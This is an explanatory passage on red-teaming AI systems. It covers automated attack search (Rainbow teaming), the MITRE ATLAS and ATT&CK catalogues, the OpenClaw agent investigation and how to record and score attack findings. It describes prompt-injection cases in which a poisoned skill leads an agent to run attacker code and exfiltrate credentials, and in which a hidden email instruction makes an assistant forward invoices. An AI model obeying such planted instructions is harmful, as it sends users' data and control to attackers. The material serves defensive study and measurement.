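In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) had already tried to make automated attacks more varied. Rainbow teaming is an algorithm and involves no teams, despite its name. It searches for test prompts and keeps them in a grid, with ten kinds of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination of risk and style.

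At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid and picks a different cell as the target. One language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and the program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. The model under test then answers the new prompt. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt produced the less safe answer. A prompt that works in one cell is often a good starting point for another, and the program did worse when the researchers made it start afresh each time.

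After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 98% against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All of these models are old now. Because the program keeps only the best prompt for each cell, a score of 92% means that it found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 cells. The score doesn't measure how many attempts failed.

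The search would be red work on the colour wheel. Samvelyan and colleagues also trained a model on the prompts and found that it resisted further attacks better, which brings the method closer to purple teaming. A similar grid could keep a purple team from choosing standard attacks that are all alike, although it would cover only the risks and styles that someone thought to include.

### Chroma teaming

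*Can LLMs be Fooled?* (Abdali, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed "chroma teaming" as an umbrella term for red, blue, green and purple teams working together to secure language models. The term leaves out yellow, orange and white teams, so it doesn't include the builders or a neutral judge. The proposal is about a page long and gives no procedure for combining the teams.

Abdali and colleagues also mix up the meanings of green teaming. Their section on it cites Stapleton's group and uses deliberately faulty code for students as its example, but a few paragraphs later they say green teaming "generates innovative solutions", which sounds more like the repair role. They also present purple teaming as a new variation, with Meta's CyberSec Eval as the example, although security staff had used the term for years.

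A paper's citations are often the quickest way to tell which meaning it uses. If it cites Wright or Cremen, green probably means defenders working with builders. If it cites Stapleton, green means beneficial uses of blocked content.

| Term | Meaning | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Green team (security) | Defenders and builders who put protections into a system | A group of people |
| Green teaming (Stapleton and colleagues) | Getting past a model's content filter for a beneficial use | An exercise |
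| Violet teaming | Looking for weaknesses and protections together, with public benefit as a goal | An exercise |
| Purple team (security) | Attackers and defenders who use each attack to improve a defence | A group of people, or their joint exercise |
| Purple-teaming (He and colleagues) | An automated search for attacks, followed by training on the successful ones | Software |
| Purple Llama | Meta's set of security tests and safeguards for language models | Software |
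| Rainbow teaming | An algorithm that searches for varied and effective test prompts | Software |
| Chroma teaming | An umbrella term for red, blue, green and purple teams working together | Several groups of people |

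## How do ATT&amp;CK and ATLAS classify attacks?

ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against computer systems. MITRE (2026), which maintains it, describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so a method normally gets an entry only after somebody has used it against a real victim. ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for AI systems, has the same layout but accepts weaker evidence, because researchers found many of the known attacks on models before anyone observed criminals using them.

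### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A tactic in ATT&CK is something the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a general way to achieve it, a sub-technique is a narrower version, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did on a particular occasion. For example, Initial Access is a tactic, phishing is one of its techniques, and phishing with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique. A criminal group emailing a fake invoice to a hospital's accountants is a procedure.

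MITRE links techniques to the groups and software that have used them, to mitigations, and to ways of detecting them. The detection advice consisted of single-sentence notes until October 2025, when version 18 of ATT&CK introduced "detection strategies" and "analytics", according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*. A strategy describes the behaviour to look for, and its analytics give more specific rules for a particular platform, such as Windows.

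The largest part of ATT&CK, Enterprise, covers organisations' computers, networks and cloud services, while phones and industrial control systems have their own parts. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October reports that version 20 of Enterprise has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 703 detection strategies and 44 mitigations. That is nearly one detection strategy for every technique or sub-technique, but only about one mitigation for every 16. A green team with the duties Wright gave it, mainly logging and detection, therefore gets much more specific help from ATT&CK than one that has to stop the attack.

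MITRE publishes a major version of ATT&CK about every six months, as its *Version History* shows, and a new version can change the categories. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes how version 19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers hiding, and Defense Impairment, which covers damaging the defender's tools. The security company SCYTHE pointed out that every detection rule, report and chart that mentions Defense Evasion now has to refer to one of the two new tactics. ATLAS had borrowed Defense Evasion from ATT&CK and still had it in the May 2026 release. A record of a tactic should therefore include the framework and version.

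### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors published the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, reports of attacks on machine learning were until then spread over academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary. MITRE relaunched the matrix in June 2021 as ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS at that release, 14 came from ATT&CK, according to the release notes (MITRE, 2021).

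The two new tactics are now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. One of the case studies, a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's own red team, illustrates both. The target was an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud computing resources. The red team could query the model and see its answers, which is one kind of model access. They used the answers to build a working copy of the model and searched the copy for inputs it handled badly. This preparation is attack staging. They then sent those inputs to the real model, which approved requests it should have refused. As CyberDefenders notes, they never touched the model's code, so a catalogue of break-ins and malicious software would cover little of their method.

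Attackers often need ordinary methods as well. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using both frameworks in the same exercise. For example, a red team might use a stolen key to access an AI agent (ATT&CK), attack the agent with a prompt injection (ATLAS), and then copy data out of the company's network (ATT&CK).

ATLAS has grown a lot since its launch, though not in its number of tactics:

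| Date | Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 2.0.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 2.2.0 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 5.0.0 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 5.1.0 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 57 |

The first three rows come from MITRE's release notes, including MITRE (2021) for October and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for version 5.0.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* credits the November figures to MITRE's changelog. For May 2026, the tactic and technique counts come from MITRE's data file (2026), the sub-technique count from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, and the case study count from CyberDefenders. Some websites report many more techniques. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, for example, gives 178, the sum of 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques.

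ATLAS gained 36 techniques in its first four years and 35 in the next eight months. By then MITRE was getting more help and AI agents were a new kind of system to attack, so the faster growth doesn't mean that attackers suddenly became more inventive.

### How mature is a technique?

Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has given techniques in ATLAS a maturity level, which shows how good the evidence is that they work:

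- **Feasible:** The technique has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** It has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** An attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATT&CK has less need for such levels because its techniques are expected to have been used in real attacks before they are added. In ATLAS, the levels keep readers from mistaking a laboratory result for evidence of widespread criminal use. They also help correct a common description of the case studies. The Microsoft exercise was a test by the company's own staff and would count as Demonstrated, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems".

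The levels are less useful for deciding what to fix first. A technique's level reflects the strongest evidence for it anywhere, so one real incident is enough for the top level. The level doesn't measure how often attackers use the technique or whether it works on a given model. The vehicle classifier described earlier might resist every Realized technique that applies to it and still be vulnerable to a Feasible one.

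MITRE adds techniques to ATLAS only after somebody has documented them, even under its looser standard. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises this reliance on past attacks and finds gaps in ATLAS's coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine media such as text and images, and agent coordination. By contrast, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts attacks that exploit trust between agents among the areas ATLAS covers best. The two reports define the area differently, and they may have judged different releases, because MITRE had been adding agent techniques quickly.

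### New techniques for AI agents

In spring 2025, MITRE added 19 techniques for generative AI, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. Several concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker who can plant a false document in the collection can influence the answer without changing the model.

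The September 2025 release focused on agents, and MITRE developed the new entries with Zenity, an agent security company. In context poisoning, an attacker plants something in an agent's memory that affects its later behaviour. In another technique, the attacker changes the agent's configuration, which can switch off its safeguards. In a third, the attacker gets the agent to send data out with its own tools, as in the stolen invoices example. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* mentions two further entries. One, which it calls a 2026 addition, is stealing passwords and keys through an agent's tools. The other, "AI Agent Clickbait", uses web pages or documents designed to lure an agent into a bad decision.

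In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced that MITRE had also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. They said a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The monthly schedule should suit a field in which products change faster than ATT&CK's six-month cycle. Expel was still giving a total of 101 techniques in August, so either the summer releases added no top-level techniques or Expel had an old number.

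The same project worked on emulation, which means replaying known attack methods against your own system to test its defences. It produced guidance and playbooks, and its first scenarios were prompt injections against a company's chatbot. The supporting code lets the user choose which model to attack. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating attack exercises. Cunningham and Dotter give no test results, so it's too early to judge how much teams would find by using the playbooks. They would be most useful to a purple team that wants to run the same attacks after every change to a model, as long as the team also tries reworded versions.

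### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across its user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, researchers publicised four ways to compromise it. MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), published on 9 February, maps these attacks to ATLAS techniques and mitigations.

One incident involved a "skill", an add-on that gives OpenClaw a new ability. Developers share skills through a public registry. Researchers put a malicious prompt inside a skill and showed that it could make the agent run an attacker's code on the user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry to make the skill look more trustworthy than it was, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. MITRE notes that an attacker can use the prompts in such a skill to make the agent do the damage, without having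 to break into anything.

MITRE's report puts the techniques from the whole investigation in one table. These are the rows that fit the skill, with the mitigations in plainer words:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Maturity | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user installs the poisoned skill | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Realized | Limit what the agent's tools may do |
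| The agent obeys the hidden prompt | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | Demonstrated | Filter inputs and outputs; restrict tool use on untrusted data |
| The attacker's code could collect passwords and keys | Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated | Limit the permissions of the agent and its tools |
| The agent could send them to the attacker | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Realized | Ask a person to approve the action; filter; restrict tool use on untrusted data |

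The researchers' skill was a proof of concept, but the first technique is marked Realized because maturity levels apply to techniques rather than incidents, and attackers had used this technique elsewhere.

Laying out an attack like this helps a defender see where to interrupt it. The first step is hard to prevent if users can install anything. But the third step fails if the agent has no access to passwords, and requiring approval could stop the fourth, as with the mail assistant. Some mitigations appear in several rows, so a small team might start with those.

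In a second incident, a researcher found a flaw in OpenClaw that could let an attacker take control of the whole computer after a single click on a malicious link. The techniques that best fit this attack are the malicious link, changing the agent's configuration, and escaping from the restricted environment in which the agent runs. MITRE's table lists the mitigation for all three as "still under investigation". The flaw also has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register of flaws in specific products. Having both records is useful because a developer can repair the flaw in OpenClaw while MITRE is still working out what to recommend for agents in general.

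*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), a note on the report, says that the team drew the incidents as a graph and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools were among the most common. The idea is sensible, but the sample is only four incidents, all from security researchers, who may prefer attacks that are new or make a good demonstration. MITRE also uses maturity as a stand-in for how likely an attack is, although its definition of maturity covers only whether the technique has worked and where.

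The report lists seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw. The rest of its table includes older techniques, such as context poisoning, which had been in ATLAS since September. The report is more valuable for its speed than for its new techniques, because MITRE published it six days after the last incident, when many people were still deciding whether to install OpenClaw.

### NIST, OWASP and D3FEND

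ATLAS sets out an attack step by step. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), instead sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to damage, what access they have and how much they know about the model. The attacker may want to damage availability (whether the system works at all), integrity (whether its answers are right) or privacy. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models. For generative AI, it adds supply chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents.

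The spammer who labels his own advertisements as "not spam" illustrates the difference. NIST's scheme classifies this as a poisoning attack on integrity by someone who can add to the training data and needs to know almost nothing about the model. ATLAS shows where poisoning fits in a longer attack, for example as a way of keeping a foothold in the system. A builder deciding who may contribute training data would probably get more from NIST's scheme, while a red team planning an exercise would get more from ATLAS.

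NIST's report also assesses the limits of mitigations for each kind of attack, which a green team needs to know before it promises a fix. Vassilev says the 2025 edition has an index so that people can refer to individual attacks and mitigations and companies can build products that check for compliance. The classification is still changing, and Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition in November, with comments invited until 18 December.

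OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes much shorter lists. Its best-known list for AI is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, and it has another for agents. These lists rank types of risk, including some mistakes by the builder. ATLAS has an entry for the instruction planted in the mail assistant example. OWASP also lists prompt injection, but it adds "excessive agency", which here is the programmer's decision to let the assistant send mail without asking anyone. A yellow team can remember ten items and check a design against them in an afternoon, which would be impractical with 178.

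All of these mainly cover attacks and risks. MITRE also has D3FEND, a catalogue of defences released in 2021 with funding from the National Security Agency. Its top-level categories include Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive and Evict, each containing more specific techniques. D3FEND connects to ATT&CK through the things that both attacks and defences act on, such as files, network traffic and user accounts. If an attack involves a malicious file, for example, a defender can look up techniques for analysing or quarantining files.

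Kalin and colleagues called for a framework for each colour, and D3FEND is the closest existing match for the defending colours. A green team could use it to describe a restriction on an agent's network access or a stricter login. But it was written for conventional systems and is poorly suited to describing work on the model itself, such as adversarial training or replacing a poisoned dataset. The mitigations in ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy are better starting points for that work.

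### From general methods to a particular system

ATLAS mitigations are also very general. MITRE defines them as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can prevent an attack from succeeding. Memory Hardening, one of those recommended for OpenClaw, is described as an aim, without the engineering needed to achieve it. The Cisco report similarly criticises ATLAS for not prescribing controls or ways of governing them. MITRE partly addresses this in a companion report, SAFE-AI, which links the threats in ATLAS to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy measures. Someone still has to choose a control, install it and test whether it works.

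A set of detection rules can cover every category in a list and still miss many attacks. Agent Threat Rules, an open collection of more than 400 rules for detecting attacks on agents, covers all ten categories in OWASP's list for agents. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* (2026) reports that the rules caught 98.0% of one set of jailbreaks collected from the internet, 38.5% of a broader set from the same source, and none of the attacks in a set called PromptInject, although each rule had passed its own tests. The rules look for patterns in text, so an attacker can often avoid them by rephrasing.

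Some of the worst results are less damning than they look. The rules caught only 1.3% of AdvBench, but that set consists largely of plain requests for harmful material, which the rules weren't designed to catch. The project deserves credit for publishing its failures, because reporting only "10 out of 10 categories" would be accurate but leave out nearly everything a customer needs to know. The project also recommends adding other protections, including human review for risky actions.

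ATT&CK has the same problem. Sundar's centre at MITRE studied 144 detection rules for Windows logs and concluded that the rules' links to ATT&CK techniques don't show how deep or how good the detection is. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". That's true, but teams can also treat a matrix of 101 techniques as a checklist.

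The number of techniques attackers use is also a poor guide to their skill. Anthropic matched 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity to ATT&CK, as described in IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI could do much of the technical work for either group. The stage of an attack at which they used AI was more revealing. About two thirds of the accounts used it for preparation such as writing malware, while 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already broken into. Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. The sample covers only people Anthropic caught and could study in detail. They were also using AI to attack other systems, whereas ATLAS mostly covers attacks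 on AI itself.

A shared framework also can't record the state of one organisation's model. The ATLAS entry for adversarial examples is the same whether a classifier misreads 1% or 60% of altered photographs, and it doesn't change when the team retrains the model. OpenClaw's developers have written their own *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which uses ATLAS to describe threats to particular parts of the product, such as its registry of skills and its connections to WhatsApp and Slack. But a company that runs OpenClaw would still have to record which version it has installed and whether anybody has tried these attacks on its own set-up.

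## What should the red team record about a successful attack?

A good catalogue entry lets somebody who wasn't there repeat the attack, judge how much it matters and check later whether it still works. The 2021 proposal doesn't specify what an entry should contain, but published reporting forms and complaints about them suggest about a dozen fields.

The table shows them filled in for an invented test of an email assistant like the one described earlier. The red team hid an instruction in a document attached to an ordinary message, telling the assistant to forward the user's invoices to an outside address. The assistant sometimes followed the instruction when the user asked for a summary.

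| Field | Invented entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data version | Assistant 3.2, on the supplier's model of 4 May | If the attack later fails, nobody knows whether a repair or a supplier's update stopped it |
| Surrounding software and permissions | Opens attachments; sends mail without asking | The team may retrain the model when it could have removed a permission |
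| Attacker's access and knowledge | Can email the user; has not seen the assistant's instructions | Readers can't tell whether a stranger could do it or only an employee |
| Goal | Send at least one invoice to an outside address | Two testers count different things as success |
| Framework technique | Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS, May 2026) | Nobody finds related entries or published mitigations |
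| Evidence | The documents, full logs, copies of the outgoing mail | Builders can't repeat the attack and may not believe it |
| Number of attempts | 200: ten wordings, 20 runs each | A lucky success looks the same as a reliable attack |
| Success rate | 46 of 200, or 23%, with results for each wording | Nobody can tell whether the next version is better |
| Harm | A stranger gets customers' names and bank details | Managers see an odd transcript and no reason to act |
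| Severity | High, with the reason and the date | Urgent and trivial findings wait in the same queue |
| Discoverer | A named member of the red team | Nobody can answer the builders' questions |
| Disclosure limits | Documents restricted; supplier told; nothing public | Somebody posts a working attack, or hides it from the person who has to fix it |

Outsiders' reports often lack the first two fields. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that they need more than a model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

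Asking for more detail in a report form helps the people who sort the reports but discourages the people who write them. MITRE's form for ATLAS has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while one of OpenAI's has seven. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six compulsory fields that asks further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. An in-house red team can avoid most of this trade-off because its test software can fill in versions, settings and permissions automatically.

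The team should write down the goal before it starts, since it's tempting to count any strange behaviour as a success afterwards. A vague goal can also undermine a large study. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for attacks that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for help with forbidden political activities. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found one request that the models clearly couldn't answer without breaking the policy, seven that were borderline and two that were fine to answer.

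The evidence should include the exact document, because a small change in wording can determine whether the attack works. It should also be short. At a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting organised by the CVE Program (2026), one panellist complained that long machine-written reports made real findings harder to assess, and asked for the minimum needed to reproduce the problem. Some evidence should stay out of the catalogue. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, keeping the output may be a crime, so the FLARE-AI form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

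### Counting successes

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, which is enough to open an entry. But it doesn't show whether the attack works once in a thousand attempts or nearly every time, so the team can't use it to tell whether a later version is safer. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) lists the need for statistical thresholds as one of two main ways in which machine learning flaws differ from ordinary software flaws.

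In the invented case, the assistant obeyed the hidden instruction in 46 of 200 attempts, so the observed rate p̂ is 0.23. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval estimates the range in which the true rate lies:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With the numbers filled in:

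- z²/n = 3.8416/200 = 0.0192, and half of that is 0.0096.
- The square root is √(0.000886 + 0.000024) = 0.0302, and 1.96 times that is 0.0591.
- The interval is (0.2396 ± 0.0591)/1.0192, or about 18% to 29%.

If the team repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate, provided the attempts were independent.

The simpler textbook method, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It gives almost the same answer here, but it is unreliable with few attempts or with rates near 0% or 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 30 cases and a rate of 88%, where the Wald interval runs from 76% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 72% to 95.5%. If 20 attempts all fail, the Wald interval contains only 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack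 can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

### Two hundred attempts or ten?

The 200 attempts in the example weren't independent. The red team wrote one template, worded it in ten ways and ran each wording 20 times. Suppose two wordings worked every time, one worked six times and the other seven never worked. That also makes 46 successes, but the team learned very little from the last 19 runs of each wording, so its sample is closer to ten attempts than to 200.

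A rough correction is to treat the ten success rates as the data. Their average is still 23%, but the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that average, rises from 0.030 to 0.132. About ten independent attempts would give the same uncertainty, and putting n = 10 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 7% to 54%. This interval applies only to wordings from this template. A template that disguised the instruction as an error message might have a much higher or lower success rate.

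Corrections of this size are common. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested models in games, found that grouping related trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that grouping related questions made standard errors more than three times as large on some popular tests, and suggests publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions. A red team should likewise report how many wordings it used.

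An entry needs more than the overall 23% success rate, because the results for each wording also change the estimate of the risk. If every attempt had an independent 23% chance, an attacker who sent five documents would have a 73% chance (1 − 0.77⁵) of succeeding at least once. But if he picks one of the ten wordings at random and sends it five times, his chance is only 28%, because most of the wordings never work. If he has tested them on his own copy of the assistant, he will pick one that works every time.

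The number of attempts allowed for each goal matters just as much. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% came from the best of 392 answers to each request and the 31% from a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. In a test on Llama 2, they repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best specialised attack in the study by Chu and colleagues scored 88%, although with a different judge.

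The judge is whoever or whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, and it is often another language model. Its mistakes feed into the rate:

measured rate = (share of real successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks on two assistants both succeed 50% of the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the second assistant looks safer. For the email assistant, the red team can avoid this problem because an ordinary program can check whether an invoice went out. A team that needs a judge should record which one it used and keep every answer. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because other researchers'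 logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Published formats

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three levels of security record. The broadest is a type of weakness, such as those in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The middle level is a flaw in a particular product, which can get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The narrowest is an instance of that flaw on a particular machine or service, which practitioners also call a finding. A red team's catalogue belongs mostly at the narrowest level, while the public formats mostly cover the other two.

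A CVE record helps customers work out whether a flaw affects them. CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg, republishes one for a prompt injection flaw in software from GitLab, which makes tools for programmers. The record lists the affected versions (16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, for example), the type of weakness and the person who found it. CVE records have no standard field for how often an attack succeeds, which seldom matters for ordinary software but matters a lot for machine learning models.

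The red team should mark its first choice of CWE entry as provisional, because it may not know which entry fits until somebody has looked at the code. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, is for software that fails to neutralise untrusted text when it builds a prompt. According to the guidance that CIRCL reproduces, the root cause may be a different weakness if the software took text from a third party it should never have trusted. The email assistant could fall under either description.

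The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by a non-profit, has more room for measurements. AVID started with two kinds of record. A "vulnerability" is a general way in which an AI system fails, and a "report" is one example of it, with details of the model and any measurements. Reports also have grades. In AVID's *Base Classes*, an "Issue" is based on a qualitative look at one or a few samples, while a "Measurement" is quantitative. The report on the email assistant would be an Issue when somebody first got the assistant to forward an invoice, and would become a Measurement after the 200 attempts.

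AVID is still small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023. A later rebuild added 277 reports, many of them imported from automated tests and from CVE. Majumdar also explains in *What's New in AVID* that users can now classify the same record under several schemes, including ATLAS techniques and a company's own categories. A red team could classify its own records this way, because managers and builders rarely want to sort findings in the same way.

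ATLAS case studies are better for describing the order of events, since they match each step of an attack to a tactic and technique. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) formally defines the format, and the ATLAS website checks each uploaded case study against it. An internal catalogue could use a similar check to reject entries that omit the version or the number of attempts.

GitLab's handbook describes a different kind of record, for purple team exercises. Each exercise has a project page, with a template for every stage from brainstorming to the final review. Before the attack, the participants discuss what they expect each technique to do and log the details in Vectr, a planning and reporting tool. The final report describes the attack, charts the ATT&CK techniques used, and gives results for each technique and defensive tool. The exercises test how well the company detects and responds to attacks,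 and GitLab says they "are not meant to deliver a list of vulnerabilities", so the handbook is a poor model for listing weaknesses in an AI system. Writing down the expected result first is still worth copying, because it shows people where they were wrong about their own defences.

### Should flaws in models have CVE numbers?

Routine scanning and patching can miss a serious flaw that has no CVE number. Scanning tools look up a product's version and report the CVE numbers that apply to it. According to Spring and colleagues, when US government rules tell civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean the ones with CVE numbers.

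Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine learning flaws were given CVE numbers, which identify known security flaws. Two of the four worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle such flaws and can issue the numbers. Their first case was gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a model's parameters during training. It produces classifiers that an attacker can fool, and nobody knew a secure way to use it. Under the CVE rules, the method as a whole seemed to qualify for one number. Several of the centre's staff disagreed and preferred to classify it as a type of weakness, like those listed in CWE. Nobody owns gradient descent, and many companies have to fix flaws with CVE numbers promptly, which they couldn't do here.

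The second case was a particular trained model. Researchers designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used person detectors. A CVE number for those models would allow more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because a pattern that also fools infrared is much harder to make. But every released model would then have open CVE numbers for an unknown length of time. The paper makes no recommendation either way.

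NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a firmer position. It compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web form. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the commands on. NVIDIA would likewise assign the CVE number to the application that exposes the model without proper controls. It allows one possible exception, for a deliberately poisoned model, because that is a distinct file that people can identify and remove.

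NVIDIA is right that giving a number to the flaw "this classifier can be fooled" would help nobody, since all classifiers can be fooled. The argument is weaker when one version of a model has a flaw that its maker can reduce by retraining. Spring and colleagues mention such a case from 2019, in which Apple fixed a numbered flaw in Face ID by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the list.

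The dispute continues. Zafran's *No CVE No Problem* mentions a working group, formed in August 2024, that is drawing up guidance on which AI problems are "CVE-able". AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities and accepts only reports, because people don't yet agree on what an AI vulnerability is. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) still treated the CVE system's readiness for AI vulnerabilities as an open question. Companies' own policies are no clearer. Of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), 64% had a channel for reporting flaws and 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

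A red team can give each finding its own number and add a CVE number later if one is assigned. For the email assistant, a CVE number would fit the application better than the model, because the application sends mail without the user's approval.

### Scoring severity

Many organisations rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score combines the answers to eight questions, such as whether an attacker can work over a network, whether they need an account, and how badly they could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The answers should describe a reasonable worst case.

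Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score the gradient descent problem. They considered an attacker who might work over a network, without an account or any action by the user. The model might be steering a car, so the attack could affect more than the model and cause a crash. The score was 10.0 even with no damage to confidentiality. They suspected that the high score was due more to CVSS than to the flaw, because almost any method or model has some terrible possible use. A red team has less trouble scoring an attack because it tests a known product with known permissions.

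CVSS still has no field for a success rate. Its closest metric is "attack complexity", which can only be low or high. The score shouldn't simply scale with the success rate, because severity also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attack that works 23% of the time is much less serious if each failure alerts the user than if the attacker can easily send another document.

A newer method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the single number with questions that lead to a decision. The GitLab record includes three of the answers: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact. These are easier to argue about than a score of 7.4. The catalogue should record harm and severity separately, because harm is what the attack did in the test, while severity is a judgement that can change. If criminals start using the attack, its severity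 goes up but the rest of the entry stays the same.

### Duplicates and failed attacks

The red team should record ten rewordings of one hidden instruction as one finding. Counting them separately would make the team look productive but give the builders nine extra tickets. The team can borrow CVE's rule that two flaws get separate numbers only if someone can fix them independently. When in doubt, the CVE rules favour a single number, because splitting a record is easier than merging two.

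With models, the team often can't tell in advance whether one repair will stop two attacks, so grouping entries is safer than deleting them. AVID, for example, keeps two reports on gender bias, with different datasets and measures, under a single vulnerability. A red team could likewise group attacks that hide instructions in documents and in calendar invitations under one finding, with a separate success rate for each. Pooling the rates would be a mistake because the combined rate would depend on how many times the team tried each route.

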